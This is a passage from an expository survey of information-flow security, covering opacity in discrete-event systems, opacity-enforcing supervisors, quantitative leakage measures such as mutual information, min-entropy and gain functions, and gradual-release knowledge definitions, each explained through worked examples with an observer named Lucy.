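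Filimonov and colleagues propose encrypting the error with a random number, so that an observer cannot tell it from a successful reply. They prove this makes a simplified version of the protocol strongly unlinkable, and say the same change would work for passports within the existing standard. An observer might still see the passport and reader go on to exchange data, which reveals that authentication succeeded. Stricter time limits would address the relay. If every session had to finish before another could start, Lucy could not keep a reader waiting while she looked for Alice.

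## Opacity of secret states, 2004–2026

Anonymity prevents an observer from knowing who performed an action, and unlinkability prevents her from knowing that the same person performed two actions. Opacity is more general. A designer can choose any property of a system's behaviour, and that property is opaque if the observer can never be certain that it holds. Laurent Mazaré introduced opacity for cryptographic protocols in 2004, and *Opacity generalised to transition systems* (Bryans, Koutny, Mazaré and Ryan, 2008) extended it to any system that moves between states.

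Let φ be the set of runs that have the secret property, and let O(r) be everything that Lucy, the observer, sees during the run r. The property is opaque if

for every run r in φ, there is a run r′ outside φ with O(r′) = O(r).

A property φ is opaque if every run in φ looks the same to Lucy, the observer, as some run outside φ, so she never knows that φ holds. For example, if φ is the set of runs in which Alice pays for dinner, opacity means that Lucy never knows that Alice paid. *Quantitative Verification of Opacity Properties in Security Systems* (2022) describes opacity as more flexible than noninterference because the designer can specify both what the adversary observes and what is confidential.

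### Learning that a secret is false

Opacity prevents an observer from learning that a secret property is true, but not from learning that it is false. Suppose a clinic publishes some of its negative test results and withholds the other negatives and all the positives. If Alice's result is published, everyone knows she is healthy. If it isn't, she may be ill or healthy. The property "Alice is ill" is therefore opaque. However, the arrangement violates nondeducibility for Alice's result, because a published negative rules out a positive.

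Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas (2013), in *Quantifying Opacity*, call a property symmetrically opaque if both the property and its negation are opaque. They use this stricter definition when revealing either answer would do the same harm, as with a secret yes-or-no vote. If the property is true in some runs and false in others, symmetrical opacity is the same as Sutherland's condition with h as the property's truth value.

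Opacity and nondeducibility give different results for a property that is true in every run. Opacity fails because there is no non-secret run that a secret run could resemble. Nondeducibility holds because it forbids only what Lucy learns from her observations, and she learns nothing new about this property from them.

Bérard and colleagues also cite an argument that a system can satisfy the one-sided definition but fail it after refinement, the step from a specification to an implementation. As with nondeducibility, settling a choice that the specification left open can remove the only non-secret run that resembled a secret one. Removing that run would violate the symmetrical definition too, so symmetry alone does not solve the problem.

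### Secrets about the present and the past

Control engineers have developed opacity mainly for discrete-event systems, which move from one state to another when an event occurs, as a robot does when it passes from room to room. An observer, Lucy, knows the system's design but sees only some of the events.

The following machine starts in state 0, and state 3 is secret.

| From | Event | To | Does Lucy see the event? |
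|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u | 1 | No |
| 0 | a | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | a | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | b | 4 | Yes |

Lucy can keep a state estimate, the set of states the machine may be in given what she has seen. Before she sees anything, the machine may still be in state 0 or may have moved to state 1. When she sees an event, she follows it from every state in her estimate, drops the states where it could not have happened, and adds any states the machine could then reach unseen.

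| Lucy has seen | The machine may be in |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 or 1 |
| a | 2 or 3 |
| a, then b | 4 |

Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, surveys the definitions that researchers have built on such estimates. The main ones are:

- Current-state opacity: Lucy is never certain that the system is in a secret state now.
- Initial-state opacity: she is never certain that it started in a secret state.
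- K-step opacity: she is never certain that it was in a secret state at any time within the last K steps.
- Infinite-step opacity: she is never certain that it was in a secret state at any time in the past.

The machine satisfies current-state opacity because none of Lucy's estimates contains only secret states. While the machine is in state 3, she thinks it may be in state 2. But b can happen only in state 3, so when she sees b, she knows the machine was in state 3 one step earlier. One-step and infinite-step opacity therefore both fail.

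K-step opacity suits a secret that loses its value with time, such as the current position of a patrol. Suppose that event c must follow a, whether the machine is in state 2 or state 3, and that b can follow c only if the machine passed through state 3. If b occurs, Lucy learns the secret two steps late, so the machine satisfies one-step but not two-step opacity. If b could follow c in both cases, she would never learn the secret, and infinite-step opacity would hold.

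To test initial-state opacity, suppose the original machine can start in either 0 or 1, and starting in 1 is the secret. After a and b, Lucy knows that the machine was in 1 just before a. But it may have started in 0 and moved to 1 unseen through u, so initial-state opacity holds. Without u, Lucy would learn from b that the machine had started in 1.

Yin notes that K-step opacity has two versions, one protecting each particular instant and the other protecting the whole stretch of time. Suppose Lucy knows that a courier visited a clinic on Monday or Tuesday but can't tell which. The first version allows this because she can't be certain he was there on either particular day, but the second doesn't because she is certain that he went.

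Whether the machine counts as opaque also depends on which states the designer labels secret. The machine can reach state 4 only through state 3, so a machine in state 4 must have visited state 3. If the designer labels both states secret, current-state opacity fails as soon as Lucy sees b.

Another definition, pre-opacity, requires that Lucy not be able to predict a visit to a secret state a certain number of steps ahead. The machine satisfies this because, until she sees a, it may still go to state 2. If she could see u, she would know that the next state was 3.

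Several intruders may also pool their estimates. Suppose one sees only u and b, and another sees only a. After u and a have happened, the first thinks the machine is in state 1 or 3, and the second thinks it is in 2, 3 or 4. Neither intruder alone can ever be certain that the machine is in state 3, but together they know it is, because 3 is the only state in both estimates.

### Why checking is expensive

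One can check current-state opacity by listing every estimate Lucy could have and looking for one that contains only secret states. This machine's five states form 32 sets, but only three of them can be Lucy's estimate.

Other small machines produce many more estimates. Suppose a machine shows Lucy a string of bits and starts in state 0, where it stays by default. Whenever it shows a 1 in state 0, it may secretly move to state 1. Each further bit then moves it to the next state, up to state 40. To work out whether the machine may be in state 7, Lucy has to remember whether the seventh most recent bit was a 1, and likewise for each state from 1 to 40. She therefore needs a different estimate for each combination of the last 40 bits, which comes to more than a trillion estimates for a machine with 41 states.

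No known method avoids this growth in every case. Yin reports that checking opacity is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. He traces the difficulty to the form of the definition, because showing that a run reveals the secret requires ruling out every non-secret run that looks the same.

Storing all the estimates takes exponential memory in the worst case. A program can save memory by following one sequence of observations at a time, but it may still need exponential time. If the system consists of several modules that run together, exponential memory may be unavoidable, because the general problem is then EXPSPACE-hard. Ten modules with five states each have almost ten million combined states, and an estimate can be any set of these.

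For secrets about the past, Yin and Stéphane Lafortune combine two estimates. After Lucy sees a and then b, the forward estimate is that the machine was in state 2 or 3 when she saw a. The backward estimate, which starts from b, is that it was in 3, because b could not have happened otherwise. Only 3 is in both estimates, so the machine was in 3 when Lucy saw a.

Opacity is undecidable for some richer models, meaning that no program can determine for every such system whether it is opaque. These models include timed automata, which have clocks that can measure time without limit, and Petri nets, in which tokens move between places and can accumulate without limit. Restricting the model can make the problem decidable again, as when a timed system may run only for a limited time.

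Lucy cannot measure a continuously varying position with perfect precision, so it makes little sense to require that two runs look exactly alike to her. Researchers have proposed approximate opacity, which requires only that each secret run resemble a non-secret one to within the precision of her measurements.

### Opacity with probabilities

Suppose the machine makes the unseen move from 0 to 1 before event a in 99 runs out of 100. After seeing a, Lucy assigns probability 0.99 to state 3. The machine still satisfies current-state opacity, because state 2 remains possible. Like the possibilistic definitions of secrecy, opacity allows leaks that make the secret very likely but not certain.

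Yin describes two ways to add probabilities. The first limits the probability that a run makes Lucy certain of the secret. This does not catch the leak, because she is never certain that the machine is in state 3 while it is there. If the secret is instead that the machine visited state 3, and b follows that visit only once in a hundred times, the probability of revealing it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1%, so a designer who tolerated a 2% chance would accept the machine.

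The second way limits Lucy's confidence after every observation. For a threshold λ, it requires that

P(the system is in a secret state | Lucy has seen α) < λ, for every possible observation α.

With λ = 0.9, the machine fails, because the probability after a is 0.99.

The second definition is much harder to check, and is undecidable in general. Lucy's estimate is one of finitely many sets of states, but her probabilities can take infinitely many values. Suppose a machine is equally likely to have settled in a secret or a non-secret state, and then shows Lucy a string of letters. In the secret state, each letter is x with probability 3/4 and y otherwise. In the non-secret state, these probabilities are reversed. Lucy's estimate always contains both states, but each x triples the odds that the state is secret, and each y divides them by three. If the first five letters are all x, the odds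 become 243 to 1.

A threshold limits Lucy's confidence but doesn't show whether she gained that confidence by observing the machine. In the five-state machine, Lucy knows from the design that the move to state 3 is 99% likely, and when she sees *a*, she learns only that the machine has moved. A designer who wants to limit what the machine reveals has to compare Lucy's probabilities before and after the observation, as conditional anonymity does.

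### Supervisors

Restricting the behaviour of a machine that isn't opaque may make it opaque. In the theory of supervisory control, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, a supervisor observes some of a system's events and can disable some of them. In the five-state machine, a supervisor that disables b makes infinite-step opacity hold, but the machine then never reaches state 4. If the supervisor can't disable b but can observe u, it can disable a in state 1, so the machine never enters state 3.

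A supervisor can also create a leak. Suppose a supervisor can see u and disables a until u has happened, perhaps because u means the machine has warmed up. Then a can happen only in state 1 and always leads to state 3. Whether Lucy can work this out depends on what she knows about the supervisor.

| What Lucy knows | Her estimate after u and a |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the supervisor | 2 or 3 |
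| The supervisor's whole policy | 3 |
| Each decision, when the supervisor issues it | 3 |

In the last row, Lucy hears the supervisor disable a and later enable it. She infers that the supervisor reacted to an event she didn't see, and u is the only such event.

The run would have been the same without the supervisor, since u and a would still have taken the machine to state 3. Lucy learns more because the supervisor removed the alternative in which a leads from 0 to 2. As with Shannon's keys, what she can conclude from a run depends on which other runs were possible.

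Researchers had worked out how to design a supervisor when Lucy knows nothing about it. They can calculate her estimates from the original machine, then choose a policy that avoids the dangerous ones. The problem is much harder if she knows the policy, because her estimate then depends on which runs the whole policy allows. The designer can't calculate it before choosing the policy. According to Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, a general solution has been missing for almost 20 years. The difficult case is when Lucy and the supervisor each see events that the other doesn't.

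Cui and colleagues solve the intermediate problem, in which Lucy does not know the policy but overhears every decision. This might happen if the supervisor sends its decisions to the machine over an insecure channel. Her estimate then depends only on decisions that the supervisor has already issued, so the designer can update it one step at a time. Their algorithm treats the design as a game:

1. It lists the positions that could arise under every possible sequence of decisions. Each position records all the estimates that Lucy may have, as far as the supervisor can tell. The algorithm discards any position in which one of these estimates contains only secret states.
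2. It then discards positions that leave the supervisor without a safe decision, and positions from which some possible event leads to a discarded one. It repeats this until there is nothing more to discard.
3. If the starting position survives, the supervisor can follow any of the remaining decisions. If it doesn't, no supervisor can make the system opaque.

The algorithm finds a suitable supervisor whenever one exists, whichever events the supervisor and Lucy can each see. Its complexity is doubly exponential because Lucy's estimate is a set of states and the supervisor must track a set of such estimates. A system with five states has 32 possible estimates and more than four billion possible sets of estimates.

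Opacity also depends on when the supervisor announces its decisions. Suppose the supervisor can see u and never disables anything, but repeats "everything is enabled" after every event it sees. Lucy learns from the extra message after u that the machine has moved to state 1, so when she sees a, she knows it is in state 3. The supervisor reveals the secret even though it has no effect on the machine. If it announced only changes of decision, Lucy would hear nothing after u, and her estimate after a would be 2 or 3. In a larger example from Cui and colleagues, the same supervisor fails to keep the secret if it announces every decision and succeeds if it announces only changes.

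If Lucy sees everything the supervisor sees, overhearing its decisions is equivalent to knowing its policy. In that case, the algorithm also solves the older problem. Earlier solutions had to assume that the supervisor sees every event it can disable, but this algorithm does not.

When Lucy sees less than this, the guarantee depends on her not knowing the policy, whereas Shannon assumed that the interceptor knew the whole method. A supervisor that controls a machine every day makes the same decisions in the same circumstances, so an intruder who overhears them all could gradually reconstruct the policy.

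One response is to make the policy unpredictable. Xie, Yin and Li (2020), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control using Non-deterministic Supervisors*, consider supervisors that choose a set of acceptable decisions and then pick one at random. Yin reports that such supervisors can make some systems opaque that no deterministic supervisor can. If the supervisor that waits for u occasionally enabled a at once, Lucy could not rule out state 2 after seeing a, even if she knew the policy. The definition is possibilistic, so doing so in one run in a thousand would be enough, although Lucy would then be almost sure of state 3.

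### Changing what the intruder sees

A designer can instead keep the machine as it is and change what Lucy can observe. Switching off the sensor that detects b, or not broadcasting its readings, makes the machine infinite-step opaque. Legitimate users may need those readings, so researchers look for policies that release as much information as possible without revealing the secret.

The system can also insert fictitious events. If it sometimes reports a false b when the machine is in state 2, Lucy can no longer conclude from b that the machine was in state 3. This works even if she knows about the method, but a poorly chosen method can fail once she knows about it. For example, the system might always report a false b as soon as the machine enters state 2 and always suppress the real b after state 3. If Lucy doesn't know this, she will take the false b as proof of a visit to state 3, but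 if she does, she will recognize a real visit because no b follows a.

### Intruders who interfere

So far Lucy has only watched and listened. Yin points out that most research on opacity assumes the intruder does nothing more, although an intruder may also be able to override a supervisor's decisions or tamper with its sensors. If a supervisor keeps the visit to state 3 secret by disabling b, Lucy can enable b again and wait for b to happen.

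Tampering with a sensor can be harder to notice. Suppose that the supervisor disables a whenever it has seen u, so the machine should never enter state 3. If Lucy can intercept and block the sensor's signal for u, the supervisor will leave a enabled. She knows that u has happened because she blocked the signal, so when she sees a, she knows that her tampering has let the machine enter the secret state 3.

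Some researchers design supervisors that keep a system opaque whatever an attacker does, and others design attacks that the supervisor won't detect. Yin criticizes this work for usually assuming an arbitrary attacker and preparing for the worst case. Real attackers have particular goals and limited resources, and he suggests modeling them with game theory.

### When one hidden path is enough

Ordinary opacity requires every secret run to look the same as some non-secret run. This is more than a robot needs if it has to visit a secret place once and can choose its route. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (Huang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as existentially opaque if at least one secret run looks the same as some non-secret run. The five-state machine is existentially opaque even if the secret is that the machine has ever visited state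 3, because a planner could stop the machine there and never let b happen.

In one example, a robot moves among four regions, and Lucy's sensors report its position but can't tell region 1 from region 3 or region 2 from region 4. The robot starts in region 1 and has to visit region 2 secretly. If it goes straight to region 2 and then to region 4, no other path produces the same readings, so Lucy knows where it has been. If it first waits one step in region 1 and then goes to region 2, Lucy gets the same readings as if it had gone through region 3 to region 4, so she can't tell that it visited region 2.

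For secrets about the current state, Huang and colleagues check this by tracking the robot's position together with Lucy's estimate of it. They delete every combination in which her estimate contains only secret regions, then search what remains for a route to a secret region. When the robot starts in region 2 and region 4 is secret, no such route exists, because the robot can reach region 4 unrecognized only after an earlier visit in which Lucy recognized it.

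They also claim that a system is existentially opaque exactly when a planner can solve the problem of keeping the robot's secret behaviour hidden. But as they define that problem, a path that never visits a secret region is also a solution, so the claim holds only if the plan must include something secret.

A more serious limitation is that Lucy must not know the plan. If she knows that the robot always waits one step and then goes to region 2, she can rule out the path through region 3, so that path no longer hides anything. Existential opacity means that there is a secret path she couldn't recognize from the map alone. A planner facing a better-informed intruder has to vary the route, and each route the robot might take needs a non-secret counterpart that it might also take.

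### Hiding what somebody knows

The secret may also be a fact about someone's knowledge. *You Don't Know What I Know* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an investor who researches a company before buying its shares. A rival who realizes that the investor now knows enough to buy can buy first, even without learning what the investor found out.

Cui and colleagues call a system high-order opaque if the intruder is never certain that the user knows something important. The user is a legitimate observer who, like the intruder, sees only some of the events. Formally, for every run in which the user knows it, there must be another run that looks the same to the intruder in which the user doesn't. This is the original definition of opacity, with φ as the set of runs in which the user knows it.

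The main example is a robot that can receive messages only in some regions. A central station sends a message only when it knows that the robot has a signal, and an intruder wants to intercept the message. The station has sensors at the bridges (g) and the red checkpoints (r), and the intruder has sensors at the bridges and the blue checkpoints (b).

| Robot passes | Robot ends in | Station sees | Does the station know there is a signal? | Intruder sees |
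|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | Region 7 | g | Yes | g |
| r, b, g, r | Region 5 | r, g, r | Yes | b, g |
| b, r, g | Region 5 | r, g | No | b, g |

The first route is the shortest, but the intruder can follow the station's reasoning and knows that a message is coming. On the second route, the station knows that the robot has a signal, but the intruder doesn't know that the station knows. As far as the intruder knows, the robot may have taken the third route, where the station couldn't have ruled out region 6, which has no signal, and would have sent nothing. The robot ends in region 5 on both the second and third routes, so they differ in what the station knows rather than in where the robot is.

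The protection depends on the message being hard to notice. The station sends a message only when it is certain, so an intruder who detects one learns that the station knows, whatever route the robot took.

The obvious way to check high-order opacity is to calculate the user's estimates and then the intruder's estimates of those, which takes doubly exponential time. Cui and colleagues found a faster method for a common kind of knowledge, the ability to tell certain pairs of states apart. It tracks only the pairs of states that the user may be unable to distinguish, rather than every estimate the user may have. The robot's map has eight regions, which form 256 sets, so there are 2^256 possible collections of the user's estimates. The regions form only 64 pairs, so there are 2^64 sets of pairs, which is still a huge number but grows exponentially rather than doubly exponentially with the size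 of the map.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems*, extend the idea to other statements about what one observer knows of another's knowledge, such as "I know that you don't know". The observer reasoning about the other's knowledge need not be an intruder. For example, an operator might want to be sure of finding out, perhaps after some delay, whenever an intruder has learned something critical. This requires a guarantee that the operator will know, because the purpose is to detect a leak rather than prevent one.

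## Measuring how much is learned, 2005–2026

A password check can't keep perfect secrecy, because it has to reveal whether a guess was right. An election with published totals can't either, because the totals depend on the votes. Both systems fail probabilistic secrecy, and so does one in which cosmic rays garble almost every message. A designer who has to accept some leak needs to know how large it is.

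In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith summed up the equation a measure of leakage should satisfy as "initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty". The difficulty is choosing a measure of uncertainty.

### Entropy and mutual information

The usual choice is Shannon's entropy. If a secret X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy in bits is

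H(X) = the sum over all x of P(x) × log₂(1/P(x)).

A secret with four equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a secret that the observer, Lucy, already knows has an entropy of 0. Suppose Heidi's password is one of four equally likely words and Lucy tries one of them.

| Result | Probability | Words left | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected | 3/4 | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 |

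On average 3/4 × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits remain, so the attempt leaks about 0.811 bits. This average reduction is the mutual information between the secret and the observation:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X after Lucy sees Y. For a random four-digit PIN, one attempt leaks only about 0.0015 of 13.3 bits.

Mutual information also distinguishes the two cosmic-ray systems. With 1,000 equally likely words and a ray that strikes one message in a hundred, Alice's screen leaks about 9.8 of the 10 bits in Bob's word. If the ray strikes with probability 0.99999, the leak is less than a ten-millionth of a bit.

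Dorothy Denning used entropy to analyse leaks in small program fragments in the early 1980s, and by 2009 Smith described mutual information as the emerging consensus. Andrew Critch's measure of exfiltration from an agent uses a conditional form of it. But mutual information is an average over everything that might happen, and it assumes that the observer's prior probabilities are correct.

### Certain but wrong

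*Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) considers an attacker whose probabilities are badly wrong. The password is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has told Lucy, the attacker, that it is A, but it is C. She tries A, and the checker rejects it.

| | Before the attempt | After the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy's probability for A | 0.98 | 0 |
| Lucy's probability for B | 0.01 | 0.5 |
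| Lucy's probability for C | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 0.1614 bits | 1 bit |
| Distance from the truth | 6.6439 bits | 1 bit |

The attacker's entropy has risen by 0.8386 bits, so a measure based on uncertainty gives a negative leak. Yet she has discarded a false belief and now has an even chance of guessing the password.

Clarkson and his colleagues therefore measure accuracy. The distance in the last row is log₂(1/b), where b is the probability that Lucy gives to the actual secret. It is a special case of relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The leak is the reduction in this distance, 6.6439 − 1 = 5.6439 bits. This equals log₂(1/0.02), which measures how surprising the rejection was to Lucy, who had given it a 2% chance. Had the password been A, the acceptance would have leaked only 0.0291 bits. If Lucy tries B next and fails again,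 she gains one more bit and knows that the password is C. The leaks in a series of attempts always add up to the total change in accuracy.

The leak of 5.6 bits is larger than the secret, which has three possible values and takes less than 1.6 bits to store, because the figure includes the information needed to correct Lucy's mistake. It therefore depends on how wrong she was as well as on the program, and a designer rarely knows how wrong an attacker is. Without some limit on the mistake, the leak has no maximum, so Clarkson and colleagues suggest assuming that the attacker gives every possible secret at least some minimum probability.

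An observation can also mislead. Suppose a program shows Lucy Heidi's bit but flips it once in a hundred runs, which has the same effect as the one-bit cipher with the biased coin. Lucy starts with no idea what the bit is. If the program flips it, she becomes 99% sure of the wrong answer. Her entropy falls by 0.92 bits, but her distance from the truth grows by 5.64 bits. In the other 99 runs, she comes 0.9855 bits closer to the truth. The average change in accuracy is

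0.99 × 0.9855 − 0.01 × 5.6439 ≈ 0.92 bits,

which is exactly the mutual information. Smith notes that the two approaches always agree in this way if the attacker's beliefs match the real probabilities and one averages over all runs. They disagree about single runs and about mistaken observers.

### One guess at the secret

Smith's own objection applies even when the observer's probabilities are correct. He compared two programs that process a random 64-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the secret's last nine bits.

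| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | About 61 bits | 9 bits |

By mutual information, the second program leaks slightly more, but the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight. The first program leaks 8.17 bits on average. Revealing all 64 bits with probability 1/8 contributes 8 of these, and the remaining 0.17 comes from the other runs, where Lucy learns only that the last three bits are not all 0.

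A result of James Massey's implies that, with about 55.8 bits of entropy remaining, Lucy would need more than 2⁵³ guesses on average to find the number. But she could still guess it the first time in one run out of eight, and most owners of a secret would care more about that.

Smith proposed measuring the danger directly. The vulnerability V of a secret is the probability of its likeliest value, which is Lucy's chance of guessing it in one try. To find the vulnerability after the program runs, one averages her chance over the possible outputs. The min-entropy leakage is then

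log₂(vulnerability after / vulnerability before).

The first program raises the vulnerability from 1/2⁶⁴ to about 1/2³, a leakage of 61 bits. For a deterministic program and a uniformly random secret, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of different outputs.

Smith points out that this measure also has a weakness. Checking whether a four-digit PIN equals 0000 leaks 1 bit, because the check has two possible results, and checking whether the PIN is below 5000 leaks 1 bit for the same reason. Either check doubles Lucy's chance of guessing the PIN, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. But after fourteen checks of the first kind, each for a different PIN, her chance is only 15 in 10,000, while fourteen well-chosen comparisons are enough to find any PIN.

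### What the observer wants

Smith also considered a third program, which prints everything except the last three bits. Its min-entropy leakage is 61 bits, almost exactly the same as the first program's. Which is more dangerous depends on what Lucy can do with the output.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, made this part of the definition. A gain function g(w, x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how much Lucy benefits from the guess w when the secret is x. Her prospects before the program runs are the expected gain from her best guess:

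V_g = the maximum over w of the sum over x of P(x) × g(w, x).

As before, averaging this over the outputs gives the value after observation. The leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of that value to the value before. If g is 1 for an exact guess and 0 otherwise, the result is min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions give credit for a close guess, or for the right answer to a question about the secret.

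Suppose Lucy may make three guesses. Alternatively, suppose a wrong guess sets off an alarm, so she would rather not guess unless she is fairly sure. In the alarm case, let a right guess be worth 1, a wrong guess 0 and no guess 1/2.

| Lucy's situation | Gain from the first program | Gain from the third program |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | About 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Three guesses | About 1/8 | 3/8 |
| One guess, with an alarm | 9/16 | 1/2 |

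With the alarm, the first program is worse, because Lucy knows when it has printed the whole secret. The third program leaks nothing by this measure, even though it reveals 61 of the 64 bits, because Lucy could have scored 1/2 by staying silent.

*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) gives an example where the choice matters even more. A database holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program picks a user at random and prints that user's name and password.

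| What Lucy wants to guess | Leak |
|---|---|
| The whole database | 10 of 10,000 bits |
| One particular user's password | 1.016 of 10 bits |
| Any user's password | 10 of 10 bits |

An attacker who wants to break into any account at all gets everything she needs. Halpern and O'Neill's information functions can be used to protect the whole database or one user's password, but they cannot express this attacker's goal. She doesn't care whose password she gets, so her goal does not correspond to any fixed part of the secret. Gain functions can express it, but the designer has to guess what an attacker will want.

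### When every measure is zero

The measures give different sizes for a leak, but they all give 0 when probabilistic secrecy holds. What Lucy sees is then independent of the secret, so it doesn't change her entropy, her distance from the truth or her best guess.

If every value of the secret has a positive probability, mutual information is 0 only if the observation is independent of the secret, but min-entropy leakage can be 0 even when the two are dependent. Suppose Heidi's message is "yes" with probability 0.9, and she encrypts it with a one-bit key that is 0 three times out of four. If Lucy hears a 0, her probability for "yes" rises to 0.96, and if she hears a 1, it falls to 0.75. She guesses "yes" either way and is right 90% of the time, as she would have been without listening. The min-entropy leakage is therefore 0, although the mutual information is 0.07 bits and the cipher fails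 probabilistic secrecy. Zero leakage for one prior and one goal shows only that the observation doesn't help with that goal under that prior.

A bound proved by Alvim's group removes the dependence on both. For each possible observation, take its probability under the secret that makes it most likely, and add these figures up to get M. Seeing an observation y can't multiply the expected gain of any guess by more than the figure for y, when one counts the probability of seeing y as part of the gain. Adding over all observations gives

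V_g after ≤ M × V_g before, for every prior and every gain function.

The logarithm of M is called the min-capacity. The bound holds with equality when the secret is uniformly random and the observer has a single guess, and M is 1 only if each observation has the same probability whatever the secret is. So min-entropy leakage under a uniform prior is 0 exactly when probabilistic secrecy holds for every prior.

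For one password attempt, M is 2, because some password makes acceptance certain and another makes rejection certain. A single attempt can therefore at most double Lucy's expected gain, whatever she wants and whatever she believed beforehand. For the ray that strikes with probability 0.99999, M is about 1.01, so Alice can improve her prospects by at most 1%. M thus allows for small leaks, which the exact definition did not. The effect of doubling still depends on the starting chance, since it is harmless at 1 in 10,000 but not at 2 in 5.

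One can sometimes rank two systems without choosing a prior or a gain function. If someone who sees only system A's output could use it to produce system B's output, perhaps by adding noise, then B never leaks more than A. For example, a form that reveals a person's country of birth leaks no more than one that reveals the city. Alvim and colleagues conjectured the converse, that if B never leaks more than A under any prior and any gain function, then B's output can be produced from A's in this way. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues credit the full proof to Annabelle McIver's group. Smith's first two programs can't be ranked, because neither output determines the other.

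### The leak in a single run

These guarantees are averages over all runs. A monitor that decides whether to stop a program needs to know how much has leaked in the current run, and subtracting the entropy after the output from the entropy before it can still give the wrong answer. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) gives the example of a program whose secret is 00, 10 or 11, with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The program prints *a* for 00 and *b* otherwise. If Lucy sees *b*, her entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the subtraction gives a leak of −0.33 bits, even though she has learned that the first bit is 1.

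They explain that the subtraction evaluates her earlier belief using that belief's own probabilities, although, given *b*, the secret was never likely to be 00. They therefore evaluate both beliefs against the better-informed one. Her old probabilities for the two remaining values were 1/16 each, which gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. Her new probabilities give 1 bit, so the leak is 3 bits.

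Clarkson and colleagues' measure also gives 3 bits here, but it compares beliefs with the actual secret. The 2025 definition compares them with the best knowledge available instead, and it works with gain functions. If Lucy has one guess, she would have chosen 00 before the run. That guess is now certain to be wrong, and her best guess has a 1/2 chance of being right, so the program has raised her chance from 0 to 1/2. The older method compares 7/8 with 1/2 and finds a loss.

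The new definition depends on knowing which of two observers is better informed, and their probabilities alone can't settle that. Soares and colleagues use the ranking of systems, in which an observer who sees an output counts as better informed than one who sees only a processed version of it. But processing can still help an observer in a particular run. Suppose a company answers whether a disease occurs in its health database, and gives the true answer with probability 2/3. To be safer, it adds a second step that changes a "yes" to "no" half the time. In one run, the truth is "no", the first step produces "yes", and the second changes it back to "no". Someone who sees the first output guesses "yes" and is wrong, while someone who sees only the final output guesses "no" and is right. Over all runs, the second step still lowers an observer's chance of guessing correctly, from 2/3 to 7/12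 if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

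## An attacker's knowledge as a program runs, 2007–2026

A programmer who knows the size of a leak still has to find the output that causes it, which is harder when some outputs are allowed to reveal part of the secret. In *Gradual Release* (2007), Askarov and Sabelfeld proposed tracking what an attacker knows after each output.

### The set of possible secrets

They define an attacker's knowledge at any moment as the set of secret inputs that are consistent with the public outputs so far:

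k(o₁, …, oₙ) = all secret inputs from which the program can produce o₁, …, oₙ as its first n outputs.

The attacker, Lucy, knows the program and its public inputs. Her knowledge is the set of secret inputs she considers possible, which is her information set with only the secret inputs kept. This set shrinks as she learns more, which can be confusing, so *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (2015) sometimes uses the set of inputs she can rule out instead and calls it her "exclusion knowledge".

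Suppose Heidi's secret h is a whole number from 0 to 7, and in this run it is 5. The program has three lines.

| Line | Lucy sees | Secrets still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program starts | Nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 1. Show whether h is odd | Yes | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2. Show whether h is at least 4 | Yes | 5, 7 |
| 3. Show whether h is odd | Yes | 5, 7 |

Under Askarov and Sabelfeld's rule, gradual release, the set may shrink only at outputs that the programmer has marked as releases. If only line 1 is marked, line 2 is a breach because it rules out 1 and 3. Line 3 is also unmarked, but it is harmless because it rules out nothing new.

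Line 3 still depends on the secret, so a definition that forbade all influence would reject it. Several earlier definitions of permitted release reject programs that release a secret and then show it again. If a program has no marked outputs, gradual release is equivalent to noninterference.

Lucy can also learn from the absence of an output. If a program shows her something only when h is not 0, and she sees it finish without showing it, her set shrinks to {0}. Askarov and Sabelfeld therefore count the end of a program as something she observes.

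### Attackers who forget

If Lucy remembers every output, her set never grows. Halpern and O'Neill recommended assuming this perfect recall when proving secrecy, because an agent who remembers more knows more. Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, showed that the assumption can hide a breach when secrecy is defined by what an attacker learns at each step.

An attacker can be modeled as a machine whose state changes with each output it observes. Its knowledge is the set of inputs that could have led to its current state. Examples in Chong's course slides *Language-based Information Security* (2012) include an attacker that stores every output, one that stores only the last few, and one that stores a single output, such as the second. The last two attackers also count the outputs they have seen.

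Here are the sets for the same program if Lucy remembers only the latest output and how many there have been.

| After line | Lucy remembers everything | Lucy remembers only the latest output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 5, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |

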